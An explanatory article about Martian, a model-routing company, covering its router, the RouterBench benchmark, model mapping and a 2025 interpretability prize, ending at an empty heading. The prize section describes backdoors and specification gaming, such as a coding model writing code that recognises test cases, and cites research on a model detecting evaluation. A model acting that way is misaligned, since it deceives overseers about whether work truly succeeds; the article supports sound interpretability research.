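# Martian: the model-routing company and its $1 million interpretability prize

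## From university research to an enterprise router, 2022 to 2024

Martian is a San Francisco company that works on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two University of Pennsylvania graduates, Shriyash Upadhyay and Etan Ginsberg, founded the company. Its first product was software that picks the most suitable LLM for each request, and the founders have described it as a way to fund research into how LLMs work inside. In December 2025 Martian offered $1 million for such research, and by 2026 it described itself mainly as a research lab.

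An LLM learns from large amounts of text and then produces text or code in answer to a request, or prompt. Many companies sell access to LLMs, which differ in price, speed and what they do well. A business building a customer-service assistant can pick one model and send it every prompt, or it can use a model router, which is software that chooses a model for each prompt. The router might send a request to tidy up an email to a small, cheap model and a difficult question about a contract to an expensive one.

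A model gateway gives a programmer a single connection to many LLMs but, unlike a router, may leave the choice among them to the programmer. Martian went on to sell both. In the sample request in Martian's *Gateway* guide, the programmer names one of more than 200 available models. The router picks the model in real time and avoids any whose performance has dropped, according to Martian's *Introduction* to that product.

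Interpretability is research into how an AI model produces its outputs. Training an LLM adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the internal computations that cause a model's behaviour. In an interview with the technology newsletter Cerebral Valley around March 2024, Upadhyay and Ginsberg compared the situation to owning a sorting program that "generally sorts things but sometimes fails". If you could see only its inputs and outputs, you could reword the input or patch particular failures, but you could not debug the program or prove anything about it.

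### The founders and their argument about incentives

Upadhyay and Ginsberg had researched LLMs at Penn since 2020 and had previously sold language software companies, according to Martian's launch announcement (2023). They told Cerebral Valley that their 2020 research was already about using several models together in working products, when, as they remember it, only OpenAI and Google were building LLMs.

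Their published work with Penn colleagues was on a different subject, education. In 2022 both co-authored a study of software that writes questions for learners. In *Improving Mathematics Tutoring With A Code Scratchpad*, Upadhyay, Ginsberg and Callison-Burch (2023) tested whether GPT-3, an OpenAI model, could tutor children in arithmetic. One version of GPT-3 worked through a set of word problems in ordinary words, and another worked through the same set in Python code. The code version solved 79.4% of them, against 63.7% for the other. The researchers then had people judge the explanations. The two versions were about equally good at explaining right answers, but when explaining to a simulated student why an answer was wrong, the code version gave acceptable corrections 99.0% of the time, against 78.1% for the other. Multiplying the success rates on the three tasks gave 77.7% for the code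 version and 48.7% for the other.

By then both founders listed Martian as their affiliation. The study is decent evidence that they knew how to measure LLMs, and comparing two models on the same task is roughly the problem a router faces. But the study involved no interpretability research, because the researchers examined only what the models wrote. It therefore does little to support the company's account that routing grew out of research into how models work.

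The founders told Cerebral Valley that a router company has a commercial reason to invest in interpretability, because firms put most of their research money into whatever improves their product. The largest AI companies sell capability, so they spend on data and computing power to train more capable models, and much less on interpretability. A router company sells predictions of which model will do well on a given prompt. To make those predictions without running every model first, it needs to understand the models, so interpretability research improves its product. The founders also argued that a problem is worth working on only if others would leave it undone. A hot-dog stand feeds people, but somebody else will open one if you don't. They said of interpretability, "Without Martian, nobody else is going to do this." The company returned to the theme in a blog post, *AI Safety vs Capitalism*,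 after safety researchers left OpenAI.

Martian gave a second reason later, in *Understanding Intelligence*, the home page it was using by May 2026. It argued that the winning interpretability methods will be those that can use more computing power. Because such research is expensive, Martian chose to sell products whose income grows with the world's use of LLMs, since consulting and one-off projects would not scale in the same way.

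The claim that nobody else would do the work is too strong. Amodei, who runs the large lab Anthropic, has argued that customers keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical jobs because no one can fully set limits on what the models do. If that is right, a lab that sells capability could also make money from interpretability. Martian's later home page advertises people who had "developed Anthropic's interpretability efforts", which suggests that at least one other lab was already doing such work. The weaker claim that the labs spend far more on capability than on understanding seems plausible.

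The link between routing and understanding models is the weaker part of the argument. A router could learn from records of which models did well on which past prompts, without anyone looking inside a model. If that works about as well as studying the models' internals, a router company has no more reason than anyone else to fund interpretability.

### The 2023 launch

On 26 March 2023, less than two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Martian posted a preview of its "model-router" with a link to a recorded demonstration. Cerebral Valley later described this as the release of the first public model router, though "release" overstates what was a demo. The company came out of stealth (working without publicity) on 15 November 2023 and announced the start of its public beta on 18 December.

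Martian's November launch came with $9 million in seed funding from NEA, Prosus Ventures, Carya Venture Partners and General Catalyst. The Information reported that NEA and Prosus Ventures co-led the round and that Martian had five people at the time.

Martian urged businesses to think of models as staff and not to give junior work to their most senior employee. By its figures, GPT-4 cost 30 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 900 times as much as DeciCoder, a small specialised model. Martian said its router was based on "model mapping", its name for converting a model into a form that is easier to study, and had beaten GPT-4 in the company's own tests.

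In SiliconANGLE's launch report, *Martian debuts novel AI model mapping technology* (2023), Constellation Research analyst Andy Thurai said that many large companies had already built in-house systems to decide which LLM should handle each request. He saw a market for the product, but thought Martian's real difficulty would be trust, because it was asking customers to prefer its judgement to their own research. New models were also arriving almost daily, so Martian would have to update its performance data just as often.

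Falling LLM prices also looked bad for a company that sells savings. When Cerebral Valley raised this with the founders, they cited the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. They argued that cheaper LLMs would be put to so many more uses that total spending would rise, and so would the value of reducing it. They added that for many customers, less of the saving came from the price of each answer than from the staff time otherwise spent repeatedly finding, vetting and connecting new models.

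Their other argument was about AI agents, programs that use an LLM to carry out a task in many steps. If an agent takes 100 steps and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A router that found a slightly better model for each step would therefore help a great deal over the whole task. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one, so it exaggerates the problem for an agent that checks its own work, though greater accuracy at each step would still help.

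### Who built the first router?

Martian has claimed to be first in several different ways, some easier to defend than others. At its launch it called itself the first AI model-routing platform. A copy of its home page from May 2024 includes the line "We invented the first LLM router." By September 2024 the company's standard description of itself made the broader claim that it had "built the first model router".

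aiXplain, a company that Hassan Sawaf founded in San Jose in 2020, has a competing claim. Its product AutoMode picks among several AI systems for each input. aiXplain's *Release notes* (2022) for 17 November 2022 describe AutoMode as a model that "routes the input to the most optimal system" according to the quality the user wants. That is four months before Martian's demo and a year before its launch. Notes for 31 August 2022, also from aiXplain, announce a version for speech recognition and mention an earlier one for machine translation.

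The dates come from aiXplain's own website, and the company has an interest in them, as Martian does in its own version. But aiXplain wrote the release notes for its users at the time, and they clearly describe per-input routing. Butcher (2026), in *Nvidia has a pre-alpha for AI model routing*, reviewed the same record and found aiXplain's case credible, with one large qualification: AutoMode at first handled tasks such as speech recognition and translation, but not general-purpose LLMs. Butcher dates aiXplain's explicit description of routing between LLMs to 2025.

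Martian did not build the first model router, if a model router is anything that picks an AI model for each input. AutoMode doesn't disprove the narrower claim that Martian built the first LLM router, but that claim may still be false. Thurai's in-house systems left no public dates to compare, and a private router could easily have come first. Researchers were also working on the idea that year. *Less Is More* (Chen et al., 2023) presented FrugalGPT, which saves money by passing a query along a chain of LLMs, typically from cheap to expensive, until an answer looks good enough. The workshop paper came out after Martian's demo, and its method differs because FrugalGPT has to run a model before it can judge the answer. The evidence supports little more than calling Martian "one of the first companies to offer an LLM router."

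### Accenture's investment

In September 2024 Accenture, a consulting and technology services firm with about 750,000 staff, announced that it had invested in Martian through its venture arm. It did not disclose the terms, so the $9 million seed round is the only investment from these years whose size is public. There is no well-sourced valuation of Martian either. One directory of routers lists it at $1.3 billion, but that matches the valuation The Information reported for OpenRouter, a gateway company that was in talks to raise $120 million.

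Accenture wanted the router for its "switchboard", a service it had launched in November 2023 for clients who use several LLMs. The switchboard lets clients test and compare models, deploy a chosen combination and keep control over it. According to VentureBeat's *Why Accenture and Martian see model routing as key*, it lacked a way to choose between those models during use. Martian's router was to choose which model should answer each query, based on the client's requirements for cost and performance. If a model or its provider went down, the router would send the prompt elsewhere. Accenture also said that new LLMs would join the pool automatically as they came out.

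Accenture wrote only that it "plans to integrate" the router, and neither company appears to have reported whether the integration was finished or how many clients used it. In August 2026, Accenture (2026) announced new services that include routing, and credited the routing to Model Engine, which it described as its own asset. Accenture may have replaced Martian's router, it may never have depended on it much, or Model Engine may be built on Martian's technology.

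### Airlock

A router that adds new models every week is a problem for large companies, which may not be able to send customer data to unvetted models. To address this, Martian launched a compliance product called Airlock alongside the Accenture deal.

A company that buys Airlock first sets policies, which are the conditions a model must meet before anyone there may use it. Upadhyay told VentureBeat that customers would be able to set these up automatically. When a developer releases a new model, Airlock checks it against the policies. A machine-written summary of Martian's launch post describes these as legal and safety checks that would otherwise delay adoption while people did them by hand. The result comes quickly, so that, in the words of Martian's home page in January 2026, "you know whether you can use it". It is meant for the people who approve models for the company's applications.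 Presumably the router then chooses only among approved models, although Martian has not said so explicitly.

Martian's public descriptions of Airlock are short and leave out most of what a compliance officer would ask. Martian names no law or technical standard, and it doesn't explain whether Airlock tests the model with prompts, reviews the provider's contract terms and security certificates, or does both. The two methods would catch quite different problems.

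Even a thorough version could only show that a model met the buyer's own rules on the day of the check. That is useful because it gives the company a record and applies the same rules to every model, but it doesn't prove legal compliance. The rules may misstate the law or leave part of it out. Whether using an LLM is lawful also depends heavily on what a company does with it. The same model might be fine for summarising repair manuals but a serious legal risk for screening job applicants, and a check on the model alone can't reveal that difference. Providers also change their models after release, so a pass can go out of date.

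### What customers reported

Martian's best-known figure for its customers is that developers at more than 300 companies, "from Amazon to Zapier", have used its software. This counts the employers of people who tried the product, so a single engineer at Amazon would be enough to put Amazon on the list. The founders gave the figure to Cerebral Valley in early 2024, it appeared again in the Accenture announcement that September, and Martian's home page still had "300+" in January 2026.

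The closest thing to a customer result comes from the Cerebral Valley interview, where the founders described an LLM answering questions from a company's stored customer data. They said that GPT-4 got about 70% right and that routing raised this to 95% at one eightieth of the cost. They did not name the customer or say how many questions there were or who marked the answers, so outsiders cannot check the result. Martian's comparison with GPT-4 on OpenAI's public tests is easier to check, because the company offered a code notebook for repeating it. No named customer appears to have published its own measurements from these years, and no independent tester appears to have published a trial of the commercial router.

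## How the router chooses a model, and what model mapping means

To use Martian's router, a developer changes one field in an existing program, replacing the name of a model such as GPT-4 with "router", according to Martian's *Switching To The Router*. The prompt then goes to Martian, and the router estimates how well each available model would answer it.

The router makes these estimates without running any of the models, according to Martian's *How The Router Works*. This is most of the product's appeal, because running every model on every prompt would usually cost more than the router could save.

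By default, the router then sends the prompt to the model with the highest predicted quality, regardless of price. Martian's *Cost Controls* lists four settings for customers who care about price: a ceiling on the cost of the request, a ceiling on the cost per million tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), a list of permitted models, and a "willingness to pay", which is the dollar value of a 10% better answer. If the chosen model's provider is down or slow, the router switches to another.

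Martian has not published the formula or the data behind the estimates in its commercial router. Its documentation attributes them to model mapping without further detail. Martian explains more about its later software kit, which lets customers train their own routers. The customer supplies sample requests, a list of models and a judge, which typically grades answers against a written rubric, for example from 1 to 5. Martian sends every request to every model, the judge grades the answers, and the router uses the grades to learn which models do well on each kind of request. Before training, the router sends everything to a single model, according to Martian's *RoutersClient*. After training, the customer sets either a maximum cost or a minimum quality, but not both. According to Martian's *Routing Constraints*, the limit can also be the cost or quality of a named model.

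The kit's package name, "martian_apart_hack_sdk", suggests that Martian wrote it for a hackathon, so the commercial router may work differently. Still, all the training data in this procedure comes from the models' answers rather than their internals.

Published router designs show what else the choice can involve. vLLM, an open-source project for running LLMs, built a router that at first sorted prompts by subject to decide how much computing effort to spend on each. vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* (2026) reports that this soon proved inadequate for real traffic. A prompt's subject doesn't reveal whether the data is private, whether a cheap server is overloaded, or whether it is safe to change models halfway through an agent's task. The last problem complicates the Martian founders' idea of picking the best model at each of an agent's 100 steps.

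### RouterBench and the selection rule

Martian's most detailed public work on routing is *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, or standard test, for comparing routing methods. It contains 405,467 answers from 11 LLMs, including GPT-4, three versions of Claude and several open models. Five of the eight authors, including Upadhyay, worked at Martian. Each record holds a prompt, one model's answer, a quality score and the cost in dollars. Researchers can therefore test a new router by looking up the results for the models it chooses, without paying to run them.

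The prompts come mostly from public tests of common sense, school mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Of the 64 tasks, 57 are subjects in one multiple-choice exam, MMLU. Hu and colleagues added 800 questions from a Martian client, a search company, to see how routers perform when some models can search the web.

Their routers choose the model with the highest score under this rule:

score = λ × predicted quality − cost

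Quality runs from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) is the amount the customer would pay for one unit of quality. If quality means the chance of a correct answer, λ is the dollar value of a correct answer.

In an invented example, Model A has a predicted quality of 0.90 and costs $0.010 per request, while Model B has a predicted quality of 0.82 and costs $0.001.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
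| 0.05 | 0.045 − 0.010 = 0.035 | 0.041 − 0.001 = 0.040 | B |
| 0.1125 | 0.10125 − 0.010 = 0.09125 | 0.09225 − 0.001 = 0.09125 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 0.180 − 0.010 = 0.170 | 0.164 − 0.001 = 0.163 | A |

Model A costs $0.009 more and is better by 0.08, so it is worth buying when λ, the value of a correct answer to the customer, exceeds $0.009 / 0.08, or $0.1125.

Martian's commercial willingness-to-pay setting uses a different unit, the value of a 10% improvement. If that means ten percentage points, a setting of 0.01 corresponds to a λ of 0.1, and Model B would narrowly win. Martian has not confirmed that the product uses the same formula, although the setting would fit it naturally.

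A small prediction error can also make the router choose the wrong model. In the same example, suppose λ is 0.2 and the router predicts a quality of 0.86 for B, which is four points too high. B's score rises to 0.171, just above A's 0.170, so the router chooses B.

### How well the simple routers did

Hu and colleagues tested two ways of predicting quality. One averages each model's scores on the training prompts most similar to the new prompt (40 of them, in the best version). The other trains a small neural network to predict the scores from the text of the prompt. Neither uses information about an LLM's internal workings, which Hu and colleagues count as an advantage of routing in general. They describe routing as treating each LLM as "an input-output black box".

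They compared both with a baseline called the Zero router, which never reads the prompt. For any budget, it chooses between models at random, using the mixture that gives the highest average quality. For example, if one model scores 60% for $1 and another scores 80% for $3, tossing a coin to decide where each prompt goes will score 70% for $2 on average. Hu and colleagues wrote that a router is significant only if it does better than this baseline.

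To compare routers over many budgets, they plotted the best quality each could reach, q(c), against cost, c. They then took the average height of the curve, which they called average improvement in quality, or AIQ:

AIQ = 1 / (c_max − c_min) × ∫ q(c) dc, taken from c_min to c_max

Both predictive routers matched the best single LLM at similar or lower cost, but neither significantly beat the Zero router overall, which picks a model at random, with well-chosen odds, without reading the prompt. They beat it on MMLU and on Winogrande, a test of common sense, and did about as well on two other tests. They did worse on a science exam and a set of programming problems.

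The routers did much better on the search company's questions. All of them clearly beat the Zero router, partly because they learned to send questions containing clues such as "2024" to models with web access. Routing seems to me naturally suited to cases like this, where one model can do something the others can't and the prompt shows that it will be needed.

 

Hu and colleagues also calculated what a perfect router, or oracle, would achieve by always choosing the cheapest of the models that answered best. On MMLU, the oracle scored 95.7% at a cost of $0.30, while GPT-4 alone scored 82.8% at a cost of $4.09. They took this as a sign that routers have much room to improve.

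The oracle's score overstates what a router could achieve, though. MMLU questions have four options, so if 11 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right about 96% of the time (1 − 0.75^11). This is only a rough comparison, because real models do much better than guessing and tend to share their mistakes. But some of the oracle's successes must be lucky guesses, which no router could predict from the prompt.

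The benchmark also covered cascades like FrugalGPT, using a simulated judge to accept or reject each answer. When the judge was wrong at most 10% of the time, cascades clearly beat both the single models and the Zero router. When its error rate exceeded 20%, their performance could fall quickly. A company using a cascade therefore needs a reliable judge, which may be hard to build for tasks without clear correct answers.

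### What Martian means by model mapping

Martian defines model mapping as converting a model into a new format while preserving the properties that matter for some purpose. The launch press release, which AIwire carried as *Martian Raises $9M for Advanced Model Mapping to Enhance LLM Performance* (2023), gives the example of turning a model from matrices of numbers into a program that people can read. It also calls the router "the first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability".

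This definition is broad. For routing, a model's replacement only has to preserve how well the model does on each prompt. A table of past scores, with a rule for finding similar prompts, does this approximately and is easier to study than an LLM. The nearest-neighbour router in RouterBench could therefore count as model mapping, even though it contains no information about how any model works. A readable program that computes the same outputs as an LLM would be a far greater achievement, and Martian has presented that as a goal. In the Cerebral Valley interview, the founders described a researcher's work on extracting features and algorithms from models. They hoped this work would improve routing in the short term and eventually let them "decompile" whole models into code.

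Martian has also described the idea in terms of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relationships between them. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and arrows that meet end to end can be combined. A functor is a map from one category to another that respects those combinations. If f and g are arrows and g can follow f, then a functor F must satisfy:

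F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f)

Here g ∘ f means "do f, then g". For a neural network, the objects could be the kinds of data that pass between layers, and the arrows could be the layers' calculations. A functor would translate each calculation into a piece of a program, and joining the pieces would give the translation of the whole network. Engineers could then test and debug the program piece by piece. Plushcap's *Model Mapping*, a summary of a Martian blog post, describes using functors to turn networks into transparent programs that people can check for correctness and safety.

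But the functor condition doesn't make a program readable. You could copy an LLM into Python as billions of multiplications, and the copy would satisfy the condition while being as hard to understand as the original. A functor can also send every object to a single object and every arrow to the arrow that does nothing, which satisfies the condition but discards everything about the model. The hard part is finding a translation that is both faithful and simple, and category theory helps more with stating that problem than with solving it.

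Martian seems to think that software can learn the translation from data. Plushcap's *Scaling AI Interpretability*, which summarises another of the company's posts, gives the example of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's internal activity into many components, with only a few active at once. Researchers hope that each component will stand for one recognisable idea. The method suits Martian's argument about scale because nobody has to pick the components by hand. However, someone still has to work out what the components mean, and a list of them is far from being a program that could replace the model.

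### Does a router need to know how models work?

Ginsberg said at the launch that routing between models is "fundamentally about understanding how they work". Martian's founders base their case for funding interpretability on the same premise.

But a router can also learn from models' past results alone, without any information about their internal workings.

Martian's own researchers have argued for choosing models by their performance. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argued for replacing large general-purpose models with many specialists, chosen by judges and routers. Most of its authors, including Upadhyay, had Martian affiliations. The paper said the system should identify "what models do well rather than how they work internally". It also cited CARROT, a router that predicts quality and cost from the prompt and that beat every individual model on RouterBench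 across the range of costs.

Access to the models' internals is another difficulty. Martian's sample request routes between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, and the ordinary paid service for each provides the model's answers but not its internal numbers. Yet the founders told Cerebral Valley that they had seen large gains from routing among OpenAI and Anthropic models alone. If so, those gains probably came from studying the models' behaviour.

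Later research suggests that a router can do well with only crude knowledge of how models behave. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routers using 33 models and 21 datasets. Among routers choosing between small models, the leading methods performed about equally well, including one that simply grouped similar prompts and needed no neural-network training. Their results were close to those of a rule that sent every prompt in a dataset to the model that did best on that dataset. Li and colleagues concluded that much of the benefit of routing may come from recognising broad subjects, such as mathematics or code.

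Martian's view is most plausible for the 410 questions in the same study that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly. Two of the leading routers got only 24.6% and 23.2% of these right, compared with at most 15% for picking a model at random. Knowledge of the models' internals might help a router identify the few that can answer. It might also help with a new open model that has no record of past answers, a problem that Quirke and colleagues listed as unsolved. Martian's argument most needs a test showing that adding internal information to a router improves its choices, but the company does not appear to have published one.

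### Martian's claims and outside comparisons

Martian's main performance claim is that its router beat GPT-4 on openai/evals, OpenAI's public collection of tests. Plushcap's *Introducing Martian*, a summary of the launch post, reports that the router won on 91.8% of the tasks and cost 20% less on average. The percentage doesn't show how much better the router's answers were, because winning a task by one question counts the same as winning by a hundred. Rerunning the test with Martian's notebook would not show whether the router had learned from the same public questions.

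The savings claim is looser. Martian's 2024 home page advertised reductions of 20% to 97% in one place and "up to 98%" in another. By Martian's own figures, GPT-4 cost 30 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a customer who sent everything to the cheaper model would save 96.7% without any router. A large saving is meaningful only if quality holds up. Li and colleagues use a stricter measure, which is the most a router can save while remaining at least as accurate as the best single model. Martian has not said whether its upper figures meet that condition. It built a tool, described in its *Benchmarking Router*, that lets customers test the router on their own applications. Such a test would be more informative for a buyer than either headline number.

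*RouteLLM* (2024) comes closest to an independent test of Martian's router, which its researchers compared with their own. Their router learns from people's preferences. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) describes its training data as 80,000 matchups from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, plus 120,000 synthetic examples. The router uses this data to predict how likely a strong model is to beat a weaker one on a given prompt, and so whether the strong model is worth its price. The comparison can't settle Martian's claims about openai/evals, because the researchers had a stake in their own method and designed it to choose between two models, while Martian's router chooses among many.

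Researchers still use RouterBench. *VL-RouterBench* (2025) credits it with the first systematic framework for evaluating routers, and *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) used its data, although the models in it date from 2023 and early 2024. But RouterBench compares research methods, and Hu and colleagues did not report a score for Martian's commercial router.

Li and colleagues tested OpenRouter's commercial router. Neither it nor several recent research methods beat the best single model, and they did not reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. That is a warning for anyone selling routers, but it is weak evidence about Martian's, since one company's router may perform differently from another's. No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have included Martian's router.

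## The $1 million interpretability prize of December 2025

In December 2025, Martian offered $1 million for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, although a router can choose between models without it. The prize focuses on code generation, in which an LLM writes or changes computer programs.

Martian compared today's AI to alchemy. Alchemists made real dyes, acids and alloys, but without chemistry they couldn't explain why a recipe worked or predict what would happen when they changed it. Martian made a similar point about bridges in its second post on the prize, which Plushcap dates to 8 December 2025. People can build a bridge without knowing Newton's laws, but building more bridges won't lead them to the combustion engine, whereas a good explanation also covers cases nobody has tried yet.

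Martian wants methods that help engineers find and fix faults such as backdoors and specification gaming. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal request without doing what was intended. For instance, a coding model asked to repair a program may write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. An engineer can see this by reading the code, but it is much harder to tell why the model did it, or whether a fix has removed the cause or only stopped the behaviour in the examples the engineer tried.

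### Why code?

Code suits this research partly because programming languages have formal semantics, rules that define exactly what each program does. A researcher can run a program, inspect the values it holds at each step (its execution trace) and test the result, but cannot check an essay in a comparable way.

Code also comes with useful labels, because software can often determine the type of data each variable holds, such as a number or text. A researcher can then check whether a coding model's internal activity tracks that type, and whether altering the activity makes the model write code for the wrong type. Martian suggests using types, test suites and execution traces in this way to help build explanations.

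An execution trace, however, records what the finished program did, not how the LLM wrote it. One model might work out a sorting program step by step while another recalls it from a textbook, and the two programs would leave identical traces. Code makes it easier to say what a model had to get right, but researchers still have to find out how the model got it right.

Martian's other, practical reason is that it considers code generation the largest industrial use of LLMs, so a clear success there would matter to many companies. Coding models now plan, use tools and edit large collections of files, and Martian wants studies of these tasks instead of toy puzzles. It also sees interpretability as roughly the reverse of program synthesis. Program synthesis produces a program from a desired behaviour, while interpretability tries to recover the program inside a model from the model's behaviour,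 which is also the aim of model mapping.

### Explanations that fail on new cases

Martian says it is optimistic about interpretability, but it built the prize around four reasonable criticisms of the field: its findings don't generalise, aren't useful, are incomplete and don't scale.

On generalisation, it cites research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. Some attractive maps did not depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a map looks the same after those numbers are scrambled, it can't explain what the model learned.

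In its summary, Martian describes this complaint differently, calling interpretability "not truly mechanistic" because it finds correlations instead of causes. The two faults often go together, but they are different, since a correlation can hold widely without being causal, as when a falling barometer predicts storms in many places without causing them.

Linear probes are a good example of the difference. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one property from a model's internal activity. If x is the list of numbers at some point inside the model while it processes a prompt, the probe computes:

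score = w · x + b

Researchers supply labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts score higher. The probe flags any prompt whose score passes a threshold. The probe can work well without showing how the model uses the information.

A probe trained on one model can also work on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports tests on four families of models. Probes trained to detect harmful requests in a base model ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well in two successors, a reasoning model and a chat model, even though further training had rotated the relevant direction in the models' internal activity by up to 35 degrees. Directions 35 degrees apart still overlap a good deal (their cosine is about 0.82), which may be why the old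 probes kept working.

The probes had more trouble with new prompts than with new models. On an independent set, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A question like "How do I kill a Python process?" could cause such a false positive. A threshold chosen on one dataset also did not transfer to another, so a company would have to recalibrate the probe on its own data.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

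Martian's best evidence that interpretability tools aren't useful comes from Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, the networks that break a model's internal activity into components. Leaving out constant terms, a standard version works like this:

f = ReLU(E x)

x̂ = D f

loss = |x − x̂|² + α × (sum of the entries of f)

The matrix E turns the model's activity x into component strengths f, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. The matrix D then turns those strengths into x̂, an approximate copy of x. Training reduces the loss, which rises when x̂ is less accurate or the components are more active. A larger α leaves fewer components active but usually makes the copy less accurate.

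A sparse autoencoder learns without labels, so it can find concepts that researchers hadn't thought to look for. But learning without labels is a disadvantage when they already know which concept they want, because the autoencoder may split it among several components or lose part of it when reconstructing its input. A linear probe learns the concept directly from labelled examples.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. The probes also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

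Other tests supported this conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results. The researchers had hoped sparse autoencoders would do better. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they said they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline (a simpler method to compare against).

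Research from 2026 reports better results for sparse autoencoders. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes using them to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Removing selected directions from an LLM's internal activity also made it more resistant to harmful adversarial prompts without damaging its general reasoning. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity). This directly addresses part of Martian's complaint, which cited steering as a task where sophisticated methods did badly.

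These results don't overturn Google DeepMind's, which concerned a different task. Google DeepMind's result counts against sparse autoencoders but not against looking inside models, since the linear probe that succeeded also reads a model's internals.

### Small circuits and large models

Martian's example of incompleteness is one of the field's best-known successes. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, can complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and they traced it to a circuit, a set of connected parts of the network. Roughly, some parts detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

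Martian objects that the circuit explains a carefully limited sentence template but not how the model handles pronouns in realistic text. In "Mary thanked John because he had waited", neither name occurs twice, so the same method wouldn't identify who "he" is. Martian also cites a study of how Chinchilla, a larger model, answers multiple-choice questions. The study's explanation was partial and failed when researchers changed the task slightly.

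The problem was still open in November 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no circuit for deception, there could still be one in the other 70%. Barez, Wu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state how much of the model they examined.

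Even an explanation that seems complete may need revising. Barez and colleagues describe three successive studies of networks that had learned group operations, a kind of calculation from abstract algebra. Researchers in the second study argued that the first explanation was incomplete, and those in the third found both incomplete and offered a broader one.

Scale makes all this harder. Martian notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have trained sparse autoencoders with millions or tens of millions of components and still covered only part of one model's activity. Reasoning models add another difficulty because most methods study a single pass through the network, which produces one token, while a reasoning model reaches its answer over many passes. Even a perfect understanding of each pass might not explain the model's overall strategy.

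More recent methods still require a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues report that a newer relative of the sparse autoencoder, which follows components across layers, can take thousands of hours of processor time to train on a model with 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. Linear probes take much less computation but give only a coarse picture. Many newer models also send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. If a researcher alters one layer, later layers may pick different sub-networks, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in the output.

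Martian has since suggested studying only the most informative stretches of a coding agent's work to predict failures early, according to Plushcap's *Beyond Static Mechanistic Interpretability*. That would save a lot of effort, but someone would first have to identify those stretches.

The survey broadly supports Martian's list of problems, but it isn't an independent check because six of its 27 authors, including Upadhyay, have Martian affiliations. Barez and colleagues are more cautious than the company about the value of solving these problems, and call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

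### The work Martian invited

One of the four kinds of research Martian suggested is better benchmarks. These could test a method on a model whose mechanism researchers already know, or measure whether the method helps with a practical job such as debugging. Martian wants the tests to cover several programming languages or subjects, and to check that a repair hasn't broken anything that worked before.

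Another is mathematical foundations. Researchers don't agree on what makes an explanation correct, or on whether to study single neurons, circuits or something else. Martian suspects that the field may be working on the wrong mathematical problem. Much recent research tries to undo superposition, in which a network represents many concepts with overlapping patterns of activity, but Martian is not convinced that superposition is the main obstacle. Its researchers are trying several alternatives, including category theory and the geometry of the models' internal activity.

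Martian also invited work on generalisation across models. For example, a researcher might build a tool that finds the counterpart of the GPT-2 circuit in a larger model, or measure how well findings from toy models predict the behaviour of realistic ones. Either project would need a rule for deciding when two mechanisms count as the same, so this work depends partly on the mathematics.

Finally, Martian wants tools for institutions such as regulators, company boards and auditors. Its most ambitious idea, borrowed from arms control, is that a developer could prove that a model lacks some dangerous capability without revealing trade secrets. The problem of incompleteness makes this difficult, because showing that a mechanism is absent requires covering nearly everything the model might do, whereas one good example is enough to show that it exists. Tools that help auditors find faults seem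 much closer to being practical.

Martian wants researchers to compare interpretability methods with linear probes, careful prompting and further training, not only with one another, because the best of several weak methods may still be useless. A method succeeds "only if it provides the tools that work the best, with no exceptions."

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar position at about the same time. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first and designing new ones only after those have failed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model knew it was being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

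The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard selects for the wrong thing. Interpretability has overhead that black-box methods avoid, so the research that continues is whatever meets the standard, whether or not it produces any understanding. The objection has some force against Martian's wording, because Martian explicitly asks for new definitions of a correct explanation, and such a definition won't outperform a linear probe at anything, at least at first. But Martian states the rule in its discussion of benchmarks, so it presumably means the rule to apply to practical tools and not to theory.

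### Illustration: a hidden fault in a coding model

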